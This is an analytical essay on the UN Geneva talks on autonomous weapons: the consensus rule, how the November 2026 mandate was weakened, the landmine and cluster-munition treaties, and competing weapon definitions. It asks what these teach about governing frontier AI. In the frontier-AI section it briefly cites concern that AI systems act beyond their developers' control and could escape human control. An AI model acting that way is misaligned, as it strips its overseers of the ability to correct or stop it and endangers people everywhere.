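# Lessons from autonomous weapons diplomacy for international governance of advanced AI

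## The autonomous weapons talks and the frontier AI question

Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss whether international law should limit weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. They have not agreed on any binding rules. In November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to write an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

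The autonomous weapons talks interest people who do not work on weapons because they are the longest-running attempt by states to regulate a use of artificial intelligence together. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, traces the first efforts at global regulation to the military field, starting around 2009 with the creation of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. People who want international rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models can learn from this record, though how much of it applies to a different technology is debatable.

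### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed a legal definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, uses nearly the same description in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

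A person switches on an autonomous weapon, and its sensors gather information about the surroundings. When that information matches a stored description of a target, the weapon attacks. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may therefore not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?") uses an armed drone to show the boundary. A drone that flies itself to its destination is not an autonomous weapon if a human operator watches the camera feed, picks the target and orders the shot. It becomes one if the machine takes over the choice of target and the decision to fire. Tanks, submarines and air-defence systems can also be autonomous weapons, as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) points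 out. AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, which is a large part of the worry, but a weapon does not need AI to qualify, because the Geneva talks are about the function of choosing targets and firing, however a weapon performs it.

Outsiders can rarely establish how far armed forces already use such weapons, because public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. The ICRC calls the weapons a reality. Activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say that drones in a few conflict zones can strike independently, but that they have not yet been widely rolled out.

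International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon it uses, every party to a war must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The dispute is over whether these rules are enough. For example, a fighter who surrenders gains legal protection within seconds, but a machine may have to interpret a gesture in context to recognize the surrender. The ICRC holds that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves questions unanswered, and that new binding rules should fill the gap without banning the whole category. It wants states to prohibit systems that target people directly and systems with unpredictable effects. For other systems, it proposes limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of operation, as well as an effective means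 of switching them off.

### The convention and its way of working

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has 128 parties. Five protocols attached to the convention contain the limits on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted under the CCW would be a sixth protocol.

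The parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party formally objects. They normally meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference, where they can give a working group a new task, set out in a text called a mandate. The group may do only what its mandate allows, so diplomats in Geneva will spend a night negotiating a single verb, and understanding what states have agreed to requires close attention to the verbs.

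### From expert meetings to the mandate of 2023

In 2013 a UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who reports on human rights, called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons, and the CCW parties took up the subject the same year. Three informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the parties formalized the work by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, which has held the talks since 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles from the GGE's work.

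The parties could have moved from discussion to negotiation at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but they did not. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, complained that the parties would keep meeting without agreeing to work towards a specific goal. It thought a process outside the convention now looked like the only way forward.

Two years later, in October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called on states to negotiate a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to finish by 2026. *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (Global Issues, 2023) includes the text of the appeal.

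The parties answered that November, in wording recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The GGE was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". "Elements" are material for a text rather than the text itself. "Instrument" is a neutral term for any agreed document, from a treaty to a political declaration, and the proviso about its nature kept that choice open. States could therefore accept the sentence whether or not they wanted a treaty.

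The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, fairly called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech that appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. But Stop Killer Robots complained, also fairly, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that states had agreed to work until 2026 and "not to actually negotiate anything".

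### The report of September 2026

The mandate gave the GGE ten days of meetings a year and set the end of 2025 as the preferred deadline, but the group took until September 2026. It met formally for 30 days over three years, with informal consultations between sessions. From the second session of 2024, it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of comments.

The convention itself was in some difficulty during these years. In September 2025 three regional groups of states reported that they could not find anyone to chair that year's meeting of the parties. Uganda's deputy ambassador eventually took the post on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and skip the general debate.

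The GGE adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session. In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference, and called the agreed elements "a monumental result". By his account, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the session, they cover:

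- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems, for the purposes of the CCW;
- the application of international humanitarian law, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgment, with some detail on how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, on the basis that users can understand its anticipated effects;
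- responsibility and accountability.

The group also recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue, but neither recommendation committed anyone to a treaty.

States' replies at the session show how much disagreement remained despite the consensus. Russia welcomed the report but said in the same statement that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It wanted states to decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Austria, one of the main advocates of a treaty, found the outcome "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still thought there was enough common ground to serve as the basis for negotiations, and warned that another mandate merely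 to deliberate would settle nothing. Britain asked above all that the next step preserve the consensus, and China looked forward to a "mutually acceptable mandate". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article about the report on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a reasonable question given what states said at that session.

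### What the Review Conference decided

Supporters of a treaty brought two timetables to the Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version on 23 October, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) gives the details in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for new law on these weapons, so he judges the talks as a participant, but he follows the drafting closely. Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal in August. In their joint statement, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call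 for international rules*, they described the conference as "the clearest path available" towards binding rules. In late October, 163 states backed a resolution on the subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

The conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems over 2027 and 2028. Anews reported from the closing press conference that the GGE will draft the text and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's account in Al Bayan, the legal form will be decided after the drafting. The parties did not agree in advance to prohibit any class of weapon.

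Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a draft on the table at about 2 a.m. still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had been removed by 3:30 because Russia would not accept them. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". He also said that the coming work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, so prohibitions are still being considered even though the word was removed.

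News coverage described the result differently. ABC Color reported that 128 countries would open formal negotiations, while Løvold wrote that the conference had failed to launch any. The confusion is understandable, because delegates who spend two years writing a common text are negotiating in the ordinary sense of the word. In a mandate, though, "negotiate" usually signals that states mean to conclude an agreement, and some delegations would not commit to that.

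Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the way to one "is still open; it's not closed". Thöni used the same phrase, and Switzerland considered it progress that the major military powers had agreed to take part in drafting a common text. The ICRC regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules and said they had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate".

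These readings hardly differ on the facts. Nakamitsu was comparing the result with what the group had been doing since 2023, and the ICRC was comparing it with what it and the Secretary-General had asked for. The result is a gain by Nakamitsu's comparison, because the group's product is now an instrument rather than a set of elements for one. It is also more than Russia had asked for in September, when its delegate wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussions. But the consensus requirement and the undecided legal nature are unchanged from the 2023 formula, and these two features matter most to anyone who wants binding rules. A state that opposes a protocol concedes nothing by agreeing to help write a text, since it can object again in 2028. The ICRC's reading therefore seems better on legal force. Nakamitsu's depends on two years of joint drafting changing some governments' minds, which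 could happen, though there was little sign of it in the previous three years.

### Frontier AI and the rules it has so far

In its statement on the conference, the ICRC tied its sense of urgency to AI more generally, saying that AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. That is also one of the main fears about frontier AI, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a weapon, a frontier model has no single function; the same model may draft contracts, write software and find flaws in other people's software. Some governments and scientists want international rules for such models because the technology crosses borders easily, a developer under strict rules in one country can move to a more permissive one, and a system that escaped human control would endanger people everywhere. Chesterman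 argues that the biggest gap is the absence of red lines, meaning outright prohibitions, on AI that people could neither control nor contain. No global treaty limits what developers of frontier models may build or release. Companies and countries have adopted hundreds of frameworks, and groups of states such as the G7 and the OECD have issued their own, but these are mostly soft law, meaning principles and pledges without binding force. The UN estimated in 2024 that seven states had joined all seven of the most important initiatives and a hundred or more had joined none. A 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain led several governments to found AI safety institutes, but within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit was titled "AI Action". The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance,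 which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

### When a lesson carries over

Matthijs Maas, whose book on global AI governance Chesterman's essay discusses, warns that responses to new technology often rest on "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". An argument from autonomous weapons to frontier AI can easily become a shallow analogy. Both involve AI and alarm scientists, and diplomats discuss both in Geneva, but these similarities are no reason to expect the same result.

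One negotiation can provide a mechanism, an account of how some feature of the talks produced some outcome. The mechanism applies to another negotiation only if the conditions that made it work are also present there. Anyone can test this by stating the mechanism, listing the conditions it needed, and checking for them in the new case.

The mandate was weakened in November 2026 because opponents of binding rules could hold out until the majority accepted a vaguer text. This was possible in Geneva only because any party could block a decision, at least one party preferred no binding rule and was willing to take the blame, and the majority preferred a weak text to none. For frontier AI, the first condition depends on which forum states choose, which they have yet to do, and the other two depend on who takes part and what they stand to lose. The lesson therefore applies to consensus forums with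 a determined objector, and we can infer little from it about AI treaties in general.

Sometimes the check immediately reveals a missing condition. Armed forces buy and use weapons, and they answer to governments, so a government's promise applies more or less directly to the people whose conduct it is meant to change. Chesterman stresses that in frontier AI, a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments have strong powers over those companies through markets, infrastructure and the supply of key inputs, but they have to use those powers, and a treaty would work only as well as the domestic law behind it. A mechanism from the weapons talks that relies on states controlling their own armies therefore needs domestic law that binds the companies before it can apply to frontier AI.

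The same caution applies to failures. States have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons in more than a decade, but this does not show that they would fail on frontier AI, where the causes of that failure may be absent. Those causes are also uncertain. The consensus rule and the opposition of major military powers have both been present in the recent rounds of the CCW talks, so those rounds alone cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires looking at weapons that states negotiated over without the consensus rule.

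## Consensus forums and the ways around them

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urges states to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, mainly because of its consensus rule. Under that rule, a text passes without a vote if no state objects. A government with mild doubts can let it pass by staying silent, but every clause has to be one that the least willing party will tolerate.

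### How a text gets weaker

Drafting usually starts when a chair or a group of states proposes a text. Delegations put square brackets around the words they cannot accept and often propose milder ones. The chair then looks for wording that meets the objections. If the most reluctant party still refuses, the chair keeps weakening the text until that party gets what it wants or is no longer willing to be blamed for holding out. Supporters of the original text tend to accept the weaker wording because they would otherwise leave with nothing.

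The Review Conference of November 2026 went through this sequence in less than two days. The chair's proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with the support of a clear majority, Løvold reports, and a dozen states backed the faster, one-year timetable that Austria, Brazil and five others wanted. His account of the drafting gives these versions:

| When | What the text would have had states do |
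|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
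| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Some of these steps were attempts to find wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. The mixture of binding and non-binding provisions resembles an idea France was seeking support for that week, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The United States had asked for something even weaker, a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

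By 2:00 on Saturday the majority had given up the commitment to a treaty, and Russia was still objecting. The supporters had made their concessions without getting a promise of agreement in return, so Russia had good reason to wait for more. Delegates in the corridors also said that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that was true, or if the others merely believed it, it strengthened Russia's position, because a diplomat who has no authority to agree can't be persuaded, and the text has to change instead. The session ended just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

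The consensus rule also protects wording that states have already agreed on. Most members of the GGE wanted to drop the word "lethal" from their description of the weapons. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it and pointed out that it was in the group's mandate and title. Deleting the word required everyone's consent, so one objection was enough to keep it.

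### Objections to procedure

The parties also need consensus to adopt an agenda, so one of them can hold up a meeting before substantive discussion begins. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, and proceedings stopped before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Thöni, the conference president, ordered informal consultations. Six hours later he still had not found a solution, and he announced that the closed-door discussions would continue on Tuesday. On Thursday, the Russian delegation repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics.

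Russia had used these methods before. In March 2022 it refused to adopt the GGE's agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in informal sessions. In November 2023 a Russian objection to observers forced the whole annual meeting of the parties to be held informally, and delegates negotiated the outcome behind closed doors, according to *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. A year later, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so the meeting was again informal (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

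Such disputes affect the substance because a conference has a fixed number of days, and a lost day hurts only the states that want a result. Closed meetings also make it harder for outsiders to see who objected to what. In 2026 the parties did not get to reviewing how states were implementing the convention, which Nakamitsu regretted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The blockages may also have deterred potential chairs. The Eastern European group gave up its right to nominate the president of the 2026 conference, which did not surprise Reaching Critical Will after the earlier meetings.

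Other states besides Russia have used the consensus rule, and not all of them oppose regulation. In 2021 the GGE failed to agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* attributes this to Russia and other opponents of a ban. SIPRI singles out India and Cuba, whose objections to most of the draft left the chair no option but to issue a summary under his own name. Cuba was later one of the 21 sponsors of the draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The rule is formally equal for all states, but Human Rights Watch argues that powerful states can use it more freely, because a small country that blocks a decision risks alienating allies it needs.

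### Why the number of parties matters less than it seems

A forum this large has trouble adopting a text mainly because it requires consensus. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a given text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99^128). Under a two-thirds rule, the text would need only 86 acceptances and would pass about 98% of the time, even if each party's chance of accepting it fell to 75%.

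The calculation shows how demanding unanimity is, but governments do not refuse at random. If they did, a chair could keep tabling the same text, and in four independent attempts it would pass at least once with a probability of 73%. In Geneva the same delegation would object all four times. A government objects when it expects the others to weaken the wording to win its agreement, and when that gain matters more to it than being blamed for the delay. If Russia is certain to block a text, another state that dislikes it can also keep quiet and stay on good terms with the majority.

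Cutting the group from 128 parties to 20 would help a lot if refusals were random, since 20 parties would agree 82% of the time. It would achieve little if refusals were strategic and the determined objector was one of the 20. A small club of leading AI states might therefore struggle to reach consensus just as the whole UN does, because the states with the most reason to object would probably be founding members.

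### The votes in the General Assembly

Silence is less useful in the UN General Assembly, where states vote and the record shows how. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has returned to the subject every year. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the votes were:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
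| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The majority has hardly changed in size. More importantly, the United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025 and 2026. The other four opponents in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Fewer than 3% of the states taking part opposed a call for negotiations, but three weeks later in Geneva the word "negotiate" was dropped overnight.

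The two results are less contradictory than they look. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a government gives up very little by voting in favour, and some of the 163 may want a treaty only if the major military powers join it. Firm support appears narrower in the campaign's own figures. Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but only a little over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

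Sixty-six is just over half of 128, and a majority of the convention's parties can start negotiations on a new protocol even if Russia is opposed. Under Article 8, as Stop Killer Robots explains, any party may send the Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. He asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. But if the conference kept to the convention's habit of consensus, Russia could attend and block an agreement. A government that is ready to negotiate on a text may also be unwilling to force a conference on Russia and the United States.

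### Three treaties made elsewhere

Three times in the past 30 years, supporters of a ban have left a consensus forum and negotiated a treaty elsewhere. In 1995 and 1996 the CCW's parties revised its protocol on landmines but did not ban them. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the 75 states at a conference in Ottawa to return at the end of 1997 and sign a ban, and 121 states did. On the last day of the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, Norway announced a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. After the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document in 2015, supporters of a nuclear ban turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority of 123 states voted in 2016 to convene a conference on a prohibition.

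| Treaty | Route | Results by 2022 | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Independent process led by Canada, 14 months | 164 parties; destruction of over 55 million mines | 33 states, including China, Russia and the United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Independent process led by Norway, 15 months | 110 parties; destruction of 99% of their declared stockpiles | China, Russia and the United States, among others |
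| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Conference convened by the General Assembly, two sessions | 68 parties; a complete legal ban for them | All the nuclear-armed states |

The figures come from Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the treaties and recommends the same course for autonomous weapons. It attributes their success partly to the voting rule, which allowed all three conferences to adopt substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority. At the nuclear conference, the Netherlands challenged the final text, and the treaty passed with one vote against and one abstention. A consensus rule would have stopped it. The landmine and cluster munitions conferences never held such a vote, but Human Rights Watch believes the prospect of one kept delegations flexible.

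That is plausible, but the organisers of those two processes also controlled who could take full part. To join the final landmine negotiations as a full participant, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty by the end of 1997; other states could observe. Norway's group set a similar condition for cluster munitions. Governments that have already agreed on the goal have little need for a veto. Both processes had the voting rule and the entry condition, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Also, an advocate chose the three cases, and all of them are successes.

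The three cases do help separate the effect of the consensus rule from that of the powers' opposition. Major military powers were unwilling to accept the ban in each case, but without the consensus rule the other states still quickly produced strong texts. The rule therefore seems to account for much of the weakness of the texts agreed in Geneva. The powers that opposed the bans did not join the treaties. At the landmine negotiations, the United States asked for a geographic exception and for reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force, and campaigners helped defeat both. The treaty kept its absolute ban, and the United States did not join.

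Governments that prefer the CCW argue that all the major military powers can take part there, and that a rule that binds those powers may be worth more than a stricter one that does not. The convention's record is a little better than its critics allow. Bot Mutiny repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new law on weapons in 30 years, which leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. But that protocol did not restrict the use of cluster munitions, which was the more contentious issue.

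The absence of powerful states can also weaken a treaty later, among the states that did join. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which borders all five and never joined. Their withdrawals have since taken effect. Most parties remain and have already destroyed mines under the treaty, but these five governments kept an absolute ban for years and gave it up when they came to expect a war with a neighbour that was free to use mines.

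### What leaving the forum would achieve for frontier AI

A voting rule stops a single state from blocking a text, but a state can still stay out of the treaty, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. How much a state's absence matters depends on where the regulated activity takes place.

Landmines and the people they injured were spread across the world. Each country that destroyed its stocks and cleared its fields made its own population safer, whatever the United States did. The companies that train the most capable AI models, by contrast, are nearly all American or Chinese. If 160 other states agreed to prohibit some dangerous kind of model, most of them would have no developers to restrict, and the companies that could build it would remain free to do so. Where the danger crosses borders, the parties would be nearly as exposed as before. The closest precedent is the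 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of whose parties has nuclear weapons.

Campaigners conclude from landmines that a willing majority should go elsewhere when a consensus forum is stuck. This is a sound way to get a strong text but much less useful for controlling frontier AI, because Washington and Beijing can block efforts to control it in any forum. It would work better for a treaty on the use of AI, in policing for example, since every government that joined could change something at home.

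Supporters of a treaty without the two powers can reply that it would influence them anyway. Human Rights Watch says that many of the 47 countries that hold cluster munitions but have not joined the convention are phasing them out, and it credits the treaties with stigmatising the weapons. It does not separate the effect of stigma from other reasons to retire an old munition. It also suggests that reluctant states can join later, but China, Russia and the United States had still not joined the landmine treaty 25 years after its adoption.

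Market access may give treaty parties more influence over AI than it did over weapons. AI companies sell to customers around the world, and parties with large enough markets could together refuse entry to any model that had not passed the treaty's tests. A developer might then find it cheaper to meet the tests everywhere than to maintain two versions. This could work even if the United States and China did not sign, whereas landmine negotiators had no such way to constrain the American or Chinese army. But the threat of exclusion applies only to models a company wants to sell abroad. It would not constrain a developer that delayed release in the parties' markets or kept its most capable model for its own research or for its government.

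## Defining what an agreement covers

Before a treaty can restrict AI models or weapons, negotiators have to agree on which ones it covers. A government that dislikes an obligation can ask for milder wording, or it can accept the obligation in full and ask for a definition that excludes its own systems. The second request may have the same effect as the first, but it sounds technical and attracts less notice and blame.

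Delegates in Geneva have argued about how to define autonomous weapons for about as long as they have argued about rules for them. In April 2018, according to a record published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, they discussed whether a "stop button" or a capacity for self-learning should count as characteristic of these weapons, and whether such weapons existed yet. Whether they exist depends on the definition. There may be none if an autonomous weapon must be able to learn and change its own targets, but if it only has to find and hit targets by itself, the guns that some warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles qualify.

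### Three descriptions of the weapon

In April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted a new protocol banning the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes the description of these weapons that the delegation had circulated a few days earlier. Under that description, the weapon must be lethal, work without human intervention or control during the whole task, and be impossible to stop once it has started. It must also kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings so that its functions expand beyond what people expect.

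Kania pointed out that this description would exclude any weapon that had a shutdown device or could tell legitimate targets from others. She also thought the Chinese armed forces were unlikely to field a machine they could not control, since they prize centralised control. If so, China would give up very little by supporting the ban. The Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary defined "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

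Chinese diplomats kept the five criteria in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) but now used them to define "unacceptable" systems. States could prohibit a system that met all five. "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them at any time, and each country would decide for itself how to regulate them. The diplomats described the definition as the key to negotiating any practical controls and warned that a broader discussion would make agreement harder.

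The American description is broader. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets on its own once activated, including systems that a person supervises and can override. The wording dates from the directive's 2012 version, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. An article from Air University, a US Air Force institution, calls the 2012 definition the most common one.

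The department defines semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. Unless an exception applies, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it. Weapons meant only for semi-autonomous use do not need this review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

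The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as combinations of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human sets the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it only to destroy objects or injure people. The group reserved the right to modify the description later and to exclude some types of system.

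### One munition under each text

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Suppose an operator draws a box five kilometres wide on a map, loads images of one model of tank and launches the munition. It compares its camera feed with the images and attacks the first match. The operator watches the video and can call off the attack until the last few seconds. The software does not learn in flight.

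This munition is lethal, but it does not clearly meet any of China's other criteria. The operator can intervene and stop it, it looks for one kind of target, and it does not evolve, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. Under the American directive it is autonomous, because a model of tank is a general class and the munition picks the individual tank. The directive also requires the senior review, because the exception for supervised systems that attack equipment applies only to defensive ones. The GGE's text also covers the munition, because it can identify, select and engage a target by itself and the loaded images are only target parameters.

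Further differences appear if the operator instead sends the same munition at a particular column of tanks that a reconnaissance team has spotted, or if the army removes the radio link so that an enemy cannot jam it.

| Text | Hunts one model of tank; operator can abort | Same munition, sent at one chosen column | Hunts one model of tank; no radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Outside the ban, probably "acceptable" | Outside the ban, probably "acceptable" | Outside the ban, but not "acceptable" |
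| US directive, 2023 | Autonomous, needs senior review | Semi-autonomous if this is its only intended use | Autonomous, needs senior review |
| GGE, 2025–2026 | Covered | Probably covered, because it could hunt | Covered |

The munition without a radio link fits neither category in China's scheme. It is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it also doesn't meet the definition of an unacceptable weapon, since it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves, which are two of the five characteristics in that definition. An army that expects its communications to be jammed has good reason to want this weapon.

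In the middle column, the Pentagon classifies a system by what it intends to do with it, so identical hardware can fall into either category. The GGE goes by capability instead. Hours before the group adopted its report in September 2026, its chair, in den Bosch, said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. By then the text also contained the phrase "specific group of targets", which is close to the Pentagon's wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the phrase refers to targets chosen by the attacking personnel, such as a particular formation. A system is not excluded if personnel set only a class of targets and the machine chooses within it. He did not discuss munitions that can work either way, but his emphasis on capability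 suggests that the description covers them.

The three texts also differ in the rules they apply to the weapons they cover. China proposed a ban, but described the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost none that an army would want. The Pentagon's description covers many more weapons, but they are subject only to a review, which can be waived. The GGE's description is also broad, but most of its firm prohibitions concern weapons or attacks that humanitarian law already forbids. Governments seem willing to accept either a broad scope or a severe rule, but much less willing to accept both.

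A country can also change its own definition without any negotiation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The following month, Tan (2026) argued for an update rather than a new start in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

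Such changes also have effects outside the armed forces. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, OpenAI's reported contract with the department rules out using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not obviously the same as human control. If the reported wording is accurate, the scope of the company's restriction depends partly on a policy that the department can rewrite.

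### How the GGE went on without a definition

An agreement's scope can depend on a single verb. The chair's draft for the September 2025 session described weapons that "select and engage" targets, and a few delegations wanted to restore "identify". Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that these delegations did not all mean the same thing by the word. Some meant recognising an object that matches a stored profile, and others meant creating the profile. Under the second reading, the loitering munition would no longer count as an autonomous weapon, because it recognises tanks from images that a human supplies. Most of the systems that worry the ICRC would also be excluded.

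In den Bosch restored "identify" over the following months and added the sub-paragraph on target parameters to rule out the narrow reading. He also removed a definition of "lethal" that had caused separate problems, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. Some observers still doubted that the new sub-paragraph would be enough. On 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's last session, the chair was circulating further suggestions for the paragraph.

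The group could adopt the paragraph because it was labelled a "working characterization". Unlike a treaty definition, which fixes what the parties have accepted, the characterisation served only the group's own draft, and any state could reopen it. Several delegations also stressed that a weapon could fit the description without being prohibited, since a separate part of the text dealt with prohibitions. A government could therefore agree that its munition was an autonomous weapon and still expect to keep it.

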